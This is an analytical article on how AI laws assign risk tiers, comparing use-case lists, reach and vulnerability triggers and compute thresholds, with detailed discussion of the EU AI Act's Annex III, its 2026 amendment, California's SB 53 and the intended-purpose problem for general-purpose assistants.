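# Classifying AI risk by listed use, by who is affected, and by capability

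## What a risk classification decides and what it can be based on

In AI law, risk classification sorts AI models, products and companies into tiers with different legal duties. The best-known example is the EU AI Act of 2024, parts of which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since changed. The Act bans a few practices, puts heavy obligations on systems it classifies as high-risk, and leaves most other AI with almost no mandatory requirements. Other laws use different criteria, such as how many people use a service, whether any of them are children, or how capable the underlying model is.

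A trigger is the fact that, under a given law, puts a product, model, service or company into a tier with heavier duties. The choice of trigger matters most for AI that can do many things. Suppose that in a single week one general-purpose assistant, running on a single model, ranks job applicants for an employer, comforts a lonely teenager, and helps someone write code that attacks a company's network. A legislator who wants the assistant in a higher tier needs a trigger that a statute can state in advance. It could be the assistant's use in hiring, its use by a teenager, its skill at writing attack code, or the tens of millions of other people who use it. Each trigger would bring a different set of other products into the tier.

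### What a tier does

A law either applies to a system or does not, and classification starts once it applies, as Gil Gasiola explains in *Rebuilding the pyramid*. Classification must assign everything in scope to a tier, even if only a residual one for whatever the higher tiers do not cover, and the tier determines the duties. The AI Act needs classification because its definition of an AI system is very broad. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *AI Risk Assessment*, mention video games and spam filters among the systems in the lowest tier. It would be odd to hold a spam filter to the rules for software that screens asylum seekers.

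A risk classification is made before anyone has come to harm, from features that somebody can check beforehand, whereas a court in a negligence case looks back at an injury and at what the defendant did. A provider whose system is in the high-risk tier may lawfully sell it in the EU only after meeting that tier's conditions. Usually the legislator has judged the risk in the abstract, for a whole class of systems. The AI Act also leaves part of the judgment to companies, who know their own products better but have an interest in the answer. Gil Gasiola thinks this mixture can in theory correct the legislator's mismatches, though it also makes the process more opaque to the regulator. Vague criteria are also expensive for companies, because a firm that cannot tell which tier it is in must either follow the stricter rules to be safe or risk breaking them by following the lighter ones.

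### What the law puts in the tier

The trigger is different from the unit of classification, which is what the law moves into the tier. The unit may be a model, a system, a service or a company.

The consolidated AI Act text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently, and fits into a variety of downstream products. A general-purpose system is a product built on such a model that keeps the model's breadth. The difference can be as small as a user interface, which Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*, a New Zealand government guide, lists among the added components. The European Commission reasons the same way about AI agents. An agent usually has some form of interface, so it usually counts as a system with a model inside.

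The European Commission's *Article 3* also defines the parties under the Act. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The company behind the assistant is therefore a provider, and the employer who ranks applicants with it is a deployer. The teenager is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A duty on deployers therefore applies to the employer, but the teenager's case has no deployer, so any duties fall on the provider.

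The unit a law classifies and the trigger for classifying it can be at different levels. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), puts companies in its top tier based on facts about both their models and their revenues. A company counts as a frontier developer only because of the computing power used to train a model. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

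The combination matters because company size alone is a poor guide. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group that the state's governor convened, cautioned against generic size thresholds. Small organisations can build influential models, as the report illustrates with DeepSeek, and leading AI developers may have few employees by ordinary corporate measures. A size test would also cover enormous companies from other industries that are only trying AI out. SB 53 avoids this last problem by applying the revenue test only to firms that already meet the computing test, but a small developer with a very capable model still stays in the lighter tier.

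### The triggers, and the part of risk each one measures

A use-case list is a list of AI applications. Annex III of the AI Act includes hiring, for instance, so a tool that ranks job applicants can be high-risk whatever technology it uses.

A population-based trigger depends on the people affected, and it has two forms. A vulnerability trigger depends on what kind of people they are. For example, US law limits lead to 100 parts per million in the accessible parts of products intended for children of twelve and under, so the intended age group triggers the duty to meet the limit. A reach trigger depends on how many people use a service. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

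A capability trigger depends on what a model can do. Nobody can measure that directly before the model is built, so legislators have mostly relied on an easily measured proxy for risk. The usual proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* divides the field differently, into properties of the developer, the cost of the model, the model itself and its impact. Under impact, it includes both the number of users and the use of AI in areas such as employment and housing. That grouping is too coarse for finding errors, because a count of users and a list of sensitive uses produce errors in quite different cases. Separating risk into its components helps show why.

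The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition is standard, but it doesn't much help a legislator choose a trigger, because probability and severity are the results of an assessment and the legislator needs to know its inputs. *Disaster risk* (2017), a definition from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), gives a more useful breakdown, treating risk as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. Hazard is the source of possible harm, exposure is what lies within its range, vulnerability is whatever makes the exposed people or things more likely to suffer, and capacity is roughly the means of coping. For example, a river that floods is a hazard, the houses on the plain are exposed to it, a bungalow is more vulnerable than a house with an upper floor, and flood warnings are part of capacity.

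Novelli and colleagues apply a similar scheme to AI, borrowing from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Their hazards include biased data, opaque models and coding mistakes. They count rights as well as people among what is exposed. Vulnerability depends on age, income, education and health, and on whether any competent body provides oversight. They work through the example of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Poor training data is already a hazard. It becomes worse if the model is opaque, because nobody can find and correct the bias, and worse again if judges and lawyers do not understand the tool and the defendant is poor and from a minority that the data misrepresent. Because these factors interact, Novelli and colleagues would let the same system fall into different tiers in different circumstances. The drafts of the AI Act they examined mostly fixed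 the tier by broad area of use.

| Trigger | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Use-case list | The kind of harm a use can do and the rights it touches | How many people the system affects, how susceptible they are, and every use off the list |
| Vulnerability trigger | Vulnerability | What the product can do to people, and how many of them there are |
| Reach trigger | Exposure, as a count of users | Hazard, vulnerability, and affected people who are not users |
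| Capability trigger | Hazard | Who gets the model, what they do with it, and whom it affects |

A trigger that measures one part of risk sorts systems well if the other parts vary little or rise and fall with it. Otherwise it can put the less risky system in the higher tier. In an invented example, hazard, exposure and vulnerability are each scored from 1 to 10 and, as a crude simplification, multiplied. A companion chatbot with scores of 6, 1 and 9 comes to 54, and a spelling checker that everybody uses, with scores of 1, 10 and 2, comes to 20. A trigger based on reach would put the spelling checker in the higher tier, even though its risk score is lower.

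The number of users is also a bad measure of exposure when the people at risk don't use the product, as in two of the assistant's three jobs that week. An employer counts as one customer even if the assistant ranks ten thousand applicants, and the company under attack may never have opened an account. User numbers are a fair measure in cases like the teenager's, where the person who might be harmed is the user.

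### Error

A trigger is over-inclusive when it catches harmless cases and under-inclusive when it misses harmful ones. Every trigger is both to some degree. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives two reasons. First, most risks vary continuously but a threshold is a single cutoff, so cases just above and just below it get very different treatment despite posing similar risks. A better number can reduce this problem. Second, the law measures a proxy for the risk. If the proxy no longer tracks the risk, changing the number won't help, and the legislator has to change the metric.

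Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) illustrate both kinds of error with compute thresholds in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. A bot that spreads misinformation may need little compute and fall below the threshold, while a climate model may need a great deal and exceed it. The first example is a good one, but the second works only against a threshold based on compute alone. The AI Act's threshold applies to general-purpose models, and software that only simulates the climate lacks the "significant generality" that the definition requires. The Act's unit of classification, the general-purpose model, therefore prevents an error that the compute trigger would make on its own.

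Their larger objection, which is harder to answer, is that rules for a general-purpose model end up broad and shallow. Such a model can screen applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce code, and each use raises different concerns. Rules that cover all these uses can only draw on what they share, which is technical properties of the model such as its size and the compute behind it. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate applications and consequences, and would reserve technical proxies for severe and plausible risks that rules about use cannot practically cover.

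But a list of uses also has trouble with general-purpose models. Novelli and colleagues point out that if nobody can foresee what such a model will be used for, nobody can foresee which rights it will affect, and the list sorts uses by the rights they affect. The two objections matter in different cases. When a model is used for hiring, an identifiable employer is using it for an identifiable purpose, so a rule about hiring can be applied. Someone who uses a model to produce attack code won't declare that use to anyone, and the network will already be down by the time the consequences are visible.

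### Cost

An accurate trigger can still be a bad one if nobody can afford to apply it. The classic treatment, *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), distinguishes rules from standards by whether their content is set before or after people act. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides what was reasonable after a crash. Rules usually cost more to create than standards but less to use, both for people deciding what to do and for whoever later judges them. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

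On this view, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a rule, and a provision that covers any system posing "significant risk" is much closer to a standard. Legislators do the work of defining a rule once, whereas applying a standard takes new work in every case, so rules seem best when there are many similar cases. There are few frontier models, which weakens this argument for using rules to regulate them. But a standard whose meaning is settled only after harm occurs offers little protection if the harm is irreversible.

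Kaplow also separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. Much of the over- and under-inclusion that people blame on rules as such comes from the rules being simple. A long, detailed rule can track risk more closely than a short one, but it takes more work to write and read. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal has this drawback, since the AI Act's broad areas, though crude, make systems easier to approve and monitor.

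A classification based on measurement depends on when the measurement can be made and whether outsiders can check it. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model only once it exists and count its users only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that a law can hardly impose duties about training data on developers who won't learn until after deployment that it covers them. The report also asks whether outsiders can check the measurement. It cites New York, where an earlier AI law risked "widespread null compliance" because companies decided for themselves whether it applied to them.

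Companies can evade a risk classification if they can change the fact that triggers it without changing the risk. According to Wang and colleagues, EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers switched to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and got crops with similar commercial traits and possibly equal or greater risks. With a use-case list, the easiest way to evade the classification may be to reword the instructions, and with a compute threshold it may be to train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

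Closing such gaps requires a law that somebody can update. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, wanted definitions of covered models to track risk, resist circumvention, and be both clear and flexible. Clarity and flexibility conflict, because developers have a harder time planning around a number that a regulator can revise every year. But LawAI also expects any threshold to become obsolete, especially a numerical one, so a fixed number provides certainty for only a few years. Legislatures have handled updates differently. Gil Gasiola notes that the AI Act's list of banned practices can change only through the full legislative procedure, while SB 53 has the California Department of Technology recommend changes, taking into account the thresholds in federal law and international standards.

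## Lists of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act imposes duties on high-risk AI systems in areas such as risk management, training data, documentation and human oversight. For many systems, whether these duties apply depends on Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

Article 6 of the Act provides two routes by which an AI system can be classed as high-risk. Its current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke. One route covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the relevant safety law must require an independent body to assess the product before sale. This route therefore relies mostly on an older judgement about which products are dangerous.

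The other route is Annex III, which lists high-risk uses of stand-alone systems. It names about 25 uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is closed, so a use that it doesn't name isn't high-risk by this route even if it belongs to one of the eight areas.

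One listed high-risk use is influencing an election or how people vote. A chatbot that a political party builds to win voters over is therefore high-risk, but a chatbot that an election authority uses to tell people where to vote is not. Software that only reads and counts ballots is not high-risk either, because the Commission does not regard mechanical counting as influence, even though a miscount can change a result directly.

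Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, the use its provider declares in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. It makes no difference whether anyone has started using the system or whether a person makes the final decision. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so a provider can't leave the high-risk tier by promising it.

### The filter

Some systems have a listed use but hardly affect anyone. Software that files job applications by job title is part of recruitment, yet it has no say in who gets the job. Article 6(3) therefore exempts a system on the Annex III list if it meets any one of four conditions:

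1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished text.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. Software that finds inconsistencies in a teacher's grading is an example.
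4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions that bear on a claim for benefits.

Systems that meet one of these conditions typically have no material influence on a decision. The European Commission reads the conditions narrowly. Software that sorts a visa applicant's papers into fixed folders loses the exemption if it also labels some of them "less useful", because that label is a judgement about the case. A provider also cannot split a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules and exempt each one. The Commission treats the modules as a single system if together they influence a decision about a person.

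On this reading, a system that meets any of the four conditions is exempt, even if some risk remains. Otherwise it stays in the high-risk tier, however little harm it could do. A tool made to help bakeries rank three applicants for a summer job is therefore in the same tier as one that ranks thirty thousand applicants for a bank.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the filter's four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any assessment or prediction. Many uses in Annex III consist of evaluating people, so this exception limits the filter mainly to clerical tools and systems that examine things other than individuals.

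Providers decide for themselves whether the filter applies. A provider that relies on it must write down its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. Neither the provider nor its customers then has to meet the high-risk tier's duties. Market surveillance authorities can demand the written assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules.

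### One hiring tool, step by step

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs, scores each applicant against a job description and shows the recruiter the top five. The recruiter may ignore the ranking.

The software infers scores from the data it receives, so it meets the Act's definition of an AI system. It isn't on the list of banned practices, though a version that read workers' emotions from a camera would be, unless it did so for medical or safety reasons. The first route doesn't apply because the software is not part of a regulated product. But it is on the Annex III list, because the employment area includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

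The tool remains high-risk because it meets none of the filter's conditions. Scoring people is more than a narrow procedural task, and producing a specific evaluation of each candidate is more than preparation. The tool also doesn't improve a decision that a recruiter has already made or look for patterns in past decisions. Even if it met one of the conditions, it would still be high-risk because it profiles people by predicting from personal data how suitable they are for a job.

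Small changes to the product alter the result. The cases below follow the examples in the Commission's draft.

| What the tool does instead | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Organises information from CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | Limited task with no material effect on selection |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Exempt | Gives a factual answer, confirmed or not confirmed |
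| Schedules interviews | Exempt | Purely logistical |
| Looks for bias in past hiring decisions, using anonymised data | Exempt | Detects patterns in completed decisions |
| Looks for deviations in hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics | High-risk | Profiles the recruiters |
| Writes a job description from requirements that a recruiter has set | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
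| Works out the required qualifications itself | High-risk | Affects applicants' prospects |
| Advises an applicant on improving a CV | Not on the list | The applicant controls it, outside the employer's process |

The list in the table works much as its designers would want. The same language model could be used in several of the rows, which differ in how much its output can affect somebody's chance of getting a job.

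A list of high-risk uses works less well for software that matches people with vacancies. Such a system is high-risk if an employment agency uses it to suggest jobs to its clients, but the European Commission places it outside the list if jobseekers use it themselves and only they see the results. The distinction has some basis, because the agency has power over which vacancies its clients see. But an app that steered women towards lower-paid jobs would do much the same damage in either setting, and a popular app could affect far more people than one agency.

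### How the list changes

Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that avoids the full legislative procedure. The new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas, and its risk must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

The Commission has to consider eleven criteria when it judges the risk. They include how widely people use the system, whether it could harm many people or one group in particular, whether those people can opt out, and whether the harm is reversible. The criteria also include the size of the expected benefits and whether the people affected are vulnerable, for example because of their age.

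Under the AI Act, reach and vulnerability affect the list of high-risk uses only when the Commission amends it. A hiring tool stays in the same tier as it gains users. Once a system is in the high-risk tier, its provider must consider whether it is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, but this duty doesn't affect how the system is classified.

Companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support, show how much the restriction to eight areas matters. They could meet several of the criteria, since they can have very many users, some of them children. But companionship isn't in any of the eight areas, so the Commission doesn't apply the criteria to them. Only the legislature could add a ninth area. The criterion on vulnerability would also fit awkwardly, because it concerns people's position in relation to a deployer, and there is usually no deployer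 when a teenager chats at home.

A companion can still end up in the high-risk tier because of one of its features. Annex III lists emotion recognition under biometrics, and a companion that infers a user's mood from their voice probably falls under that listing. One that infers the same mood from typed messages could pose the same danger to a teenager, but it probably isn't covered, because the Commission's draft treats analysis of the content of text as outside biometric data.

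The EU AI Act bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation, if it distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A text-only companion chatbot that doesn't do this is not classed as high-risk and is subject to little more than transparency rules. Some legislatures have instead passed separate laws on companion chatbots. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that members of the Act's Advisory Forum discussed companion chatbots in November 2026 as a possible subject for their advice.

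Removing a use from the list is easier than adding one in one respect, because the limit to existing areas doesn't apply. The Commission may remove a use that no longer poses significant risks, provided this doesn't lower the overall level of protection. It must review the list every year. It can also change the filter, but to add or loosen a condition it needs concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk.

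### What the 2026 amendment changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to start. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months, and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

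One reason was that companies lacked the technical standards they would need to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, traces the delay. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The Commission was also late with its guidelines on classification, which were due on 2 February 2026. It published the draft on 19 May. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* describes this lag as a major reason the postponement went through so quickly. The Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026, but they won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

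Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only given itself more time. That is about right for Annex III, whose eight areas and four filter conditions are unchanged. The product route changed more. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, or checks quality, no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment also removed machinery from the products to which the full high-risk rules apply directly, and left the details to further legislation.

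The amendment also added two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts them as one practice, so its total is nine banned practices rather than ten.

These bans are drafted differently from Annex III. A provider breaks them by selling a system intended for such material. A provider can also break them without that intention if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material out of the system without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. An image generator marketed for holiday cards could therefore be illegal. The legislature evidently did not want to rely on declared purposes for this kind of harm, so it also considered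 what the system can do and how well its provider has secured it.

The Annex III duties have not started, so no regulator has yet enforced them or punished a provider for abusing the filter, and nobody knows how many providers will claim it. Certain deployers of Annex III systems will have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The template for that assessment is still a draft, and Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on it until 15 January 2027.

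### Lists in Colorado, Washington and Canberra

Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, classifies a system as high-risk if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision is one that materially affects someone's access to, or terms for, education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. This list includes housing and legal services, which have no entry of their own in Annex III, but omits policing and border control, which take up much of that annex. Colorado's approach is otherwise close to the EU's, and it also exempts narrow procedural tasks. The legislature postponed the act in 2025, before any of its duties had applied.

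The US federal government uses a list for its own AI. Memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memo also lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact. An agency can rebut the presumption if a particular use doesn't meet the definition, and a use that isn't listed can still meet it. This avoids the main weakness of a closed list, but it relies on each agency to judge its own systems.

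In September 2024, the Australian government consulted the public on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. It proposed to identify high-risk uses by broad principles, such as the severity and extent of possible harm, and asked whether respondents would prefer a list like the EU's. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government set the mandatory guardrails aside without legislating either approach and chose to rely mainly on existing laws.

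### How clearly a list sorts real systems

The fullest test of the EU list so far, done only on paper, is *AI Act* (2023) by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. The initiative took 106 AI systems from a public library of business examples and tried to classify each one under the draft Act. The systems came from ten corporate functions, including purchasing, marketing and human resources.

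The researchers classified 19 systems (18%) as high-risk and 44 (42%) as low-risk, and thought one might be prohibited. They could not classify the remaining 42 (40%), so the high-risk share could be from 18% to 58%. The Commission had expected between 5% and 15%.

The share of unclear cases varied widely by business function. In human resources, nine of the ten systems were clearly high-risk and one was unclear. In marketing and sales, 13 of 14 were clearly low-risk. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear. A list seems to work well for the uses its drafters had in mind and for very different uses, but badly for those in between.

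These percentages aren't estimates for the whole market, because the examples came from public sources, covered only general office functions, and left out AI built into products. The initiative has an interest in showing that the rules are burdensome. It didn't report testing whether two people would classify the same system alike, which would have been the most direct measure of clarity. It also noted that officials in the European institutions would have put most of the unclear cases in the lower tier.

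The law has also changed since appliedAI did its study, which used drafts from 2021 and 2022 that did not contain the filter in its final form. appliedAI couldn't tell, for example, whether a company that looks for money laundering because the law requires it to is acting on behalf of the police. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an accounting firm that does this acts for itself, and its system is not high-risk under the law enforcement area. The 2026 amendment also reduces the doubt about safety components. A repeat of the study today would probably leave fewer systems unclear, but nobody seems to have published one.

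New York City's Local Law 144 is in effect a list of one use, automated tools for hiring and promotion. The city began to enforce it in July 2023. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and transparency notices from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because its duties apply only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit may have no such tool, may have decided its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which.

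The EU's filter has a similar weakness because it also depends on a company's own view of how much its software influences decisions. But a provider that uses the filter must register the system and keep a written justification, whereas a New York employer that decides it is out of scope does not have to tell anyone. The EU register should make claimed exemptions visible, but it will not show providers that conclude their product was never on the list, because they have nothing to register.

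### Are the categories justified?

A list gives companies certainty, at least in clear cases. The maker of the CV-ranking tool can find out that the tool will be high-risk before writing any code, and the answer won't change if the tool becomes popular. But the Commission's draft guidance on Annex III alone runs to 147 pages, roughly as one would expect from Kaplow's point that detailed rules take more work to write and read.

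A list also keeps the burden proportionate, because most software falls outside it, and it connects the duties to a particular right. The European Commission says it lists recruitment because hiring is the main way into the labour market, employers have more power and information than applicants, and a rejection can affect somebody's livelihood. These reasons show that the provider should test whether the tool treats groups of applicants unfairly, which a count of users or FLOP would not show.

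It is unclear whether the legislature chose the right uses. New uses must pass the eleven criteria of Article 7 to be added to Annex III, but no official document explains how the original entries would have done against them. The Commission relied heavily on public consultation when preparing the Act and conceded that representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the member states added further uses during the negotiations, with little explanation. The list looks more like a political compromise than the result of a risk assessment. It also covers whole categories, so a provider cannot argue that its own product is unusually safe or that the benefits outweigh the risks.

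The complaint about evidence is partly unfair. Good statistics on harm are usually available only after a technology is in wide use, and a legislature that waits for them lets the harm happen first. Europe also had older reasons to single out some of these areas. EU equality law, for instance, has long covered access to employment. And an applicant rejected because of a disability has been wronged whether or not such cases are common. These reasons support having employment on the list, but they don't explain why an agency's job-matching system is on it and a jobseeker's app is not. Evidence would help most in drawing that sort of line.

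Defenders of the Act can point out that the filter does allow case-by-case assessment. But that assessment is based only on a system's role in a decision, not on how much harm the decision could do or to how many people. A fuller assessment would exempt the bakery's ranking tool, but it would also require companies to judge the danger of their own products under a vague standard. New York gave companies much less discretion than that, with discouraging results.

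The objection about evidence is harder to answer, though that may change once the register fills up and authorities start to investigate complaints. The Commission's yearly reviews could then show which entries cover harmless systems and which harmful uses the list leaves out. Until December 2027, those reviews will have little evidence to use.

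## Intended purpose and general-purpose models

The AI Act has to classify systems by use before anyone uses them to rank applicants or refuse loans, so it relies on the provider's description of what a system is for.

Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. EU law on medical devices has a nearly identical definition. The intended purpose depends on how the provider presents the product in its materials, including brochures, rather than on the provider's private intentions. An advertisement that shows a recruiter using a product can therefore put it in the high-risk tier even if the manual never mentions hiring. The European Commission considers the test met if the intended purpose includes a listed use, even if it also includes many other uses.

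### Purpose and misuse

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, software that advises jobseekers on improving their CVs is not on the Annex III list, because jobseekers control it. A recruiter could paste in applicants' CVs and shortlist the people for whom the software suggests the fewest changes. The provider could easily have foreseen this use, but it isn't the intended purpose, so the software stays outside the high-risk tier.

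A system's intended purpose determines whether it falls in that tier and the duties apply. If it does, the provider must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use.

For specialised software, the Commission's draft guidelines distinguish between what a tool is intended for and what it could be used for. A tool for evaluating tenders does not become high-risk just because it could evaluate an offer from a self-employed person, which would be close to choosing someone for a job. It stays out of the high-risk tier as long as its provider intends it to judge proposals and its use doesn't in practice select or exclude the people who submit them. This test is workable because tender software has a specific purpose, but the provider of a general-purpose assistant may have had no particular use in mind.

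### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal assumed that whoever builds an AI system knows what it is for. It sorted systems by use and had no category for a model without a specific purpose. A buyer who changed a system's purpose would have become responsible as its provider, but only if the system was already high-risk.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted its position in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It wanted an adapted version of the high-risk requirements to apply to any general-purpose system that may be used for a high-risk purpose. A provider could avoid these requirements by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions, but the exclusion had to be in good faith and would not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. A provider that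 learned of such misuse would also have had to take steps against it.

In June 2023, Parliament instead proposed separate duties for providers of "foundation models", its term for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. These duties included data governance and the reduction of foreseeable risks, and they would have applied regardless of how anyone later used the model.

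During the final negotiations, DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association for technology companies, asked for a "light-touch approach" that would avoid treating every system without an intended purpose as high-risk. The Act of 2024 is closer to Parliament's version and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The chapter has applied since August 2025. Providers of these models must, for example, give information to companies that build on them, and the most capable models are in a systemic-risk tier with further duties.

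But the new chapter classifies models, and the assistant that somebody opens in a browser is a system, so whether it is on the high-risk list still depends on its intended purpose. The final text omits the Council's clause on exclusions, and its definition of intended purpose has no special provision for products that aren't meant for a particular task. The Commission knew that this was unresolved. In 2025 it asked companies and others how the notion of intended purpose should work for general-purpose systems, as the questionnaire in AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* shows.

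### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 covers general-purpose systems and other systems with several purposes. If a provider presents such a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose and the system as high-risk. This applies particularly where the uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do.

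The provider's contracts, terms of service and usage policy count as evidence of intended purpose, as do its advertising and technical documents. A limit on use counts only if it is clear and concrete and all these materials are consistent with it. For example, a system would still be high-risk if the company's terms forbid using it for recruitment but its website shows it shortlisting job candidates.

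The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes paragraph 12 as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. Another law firm, William Fry, applies the same warning to enterprise copilots, the assistants that companies add to their office software, in *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*. Copilots are probably more exposed to this presumption than consumer chatbots because their makers sell them to whole companies, including HR departments.

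No final version of the guidelines seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so it isn't publicly known whether the Commission will keep paragraph 12. The consultation was due to end on 23 June, but the Commission extended it by a month. The final version won't be binding. However, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, predicts that market surveillance authorities will start from the Commission's interpretation, so a provider that departs from it would need to document its reasons.

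### The dilemma

Paragraph 12 responds to a dilemma that follows from four premises:

1. A stand-alone system is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes a listed use.
2. The intended purpose is whatever use the provider describes.
3. The provider of a general assistant describes it as suitable for almost any task.
4. Almost any task includes ranking job applicants, marking exams and most other listed uses.

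One remaining question is whether a provider that offers an assistant for almost any task intends each of those tasks. If it does, the classification is heavily over-inclusive, because nearly every assistant is high-risk, even for a customer who only wants recipes. The duties would also be hard to carry out. Compliance with the high-risk requirements depends partly on a system's intended purpose, since a provider can't show that a system is accurate enough without knowing what it is for. The provider would need evidence for about 25 listed uses, including those involving asylum claims, credit scores and emergency calls. That would probably lead to the broad and shallow compliance that Wang and colleagues expect from rules for general-purpose models.

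If general descriptions don't count, or if an exclusion always overrides them, a provider can leave the high-risk tier by adding a sentence to its terms. The assistant would still rank applicants just as well, and recruiters would have the same reasons to use it. The classification would then be under-inclusive and easy to evade.

Paragraph 12 allows exclusions, but a company that wants to leave the high-risk tier has to stop selling to recruiters. This requirement costs a maker of office software real revenue, and it prevents a provider from profiting from a use that it officially forbids. A provider that never had much interest in recruiters, though, loses little revenue by excluding hiring, and some of its users will rank applicants anyway. If most providers exclude every listed use, every usage policy may eventually contain the same long clause, and very few assistants may be classified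 as high-risk.

The software trade association BSA argues in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines turns a test of purpose into a test of capability, since no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. This overstates what the Commission asks for. Paragraph 12 concerns how a provider presents and limits its product, and a provider can exclude a use in writing without making it technically impossible.

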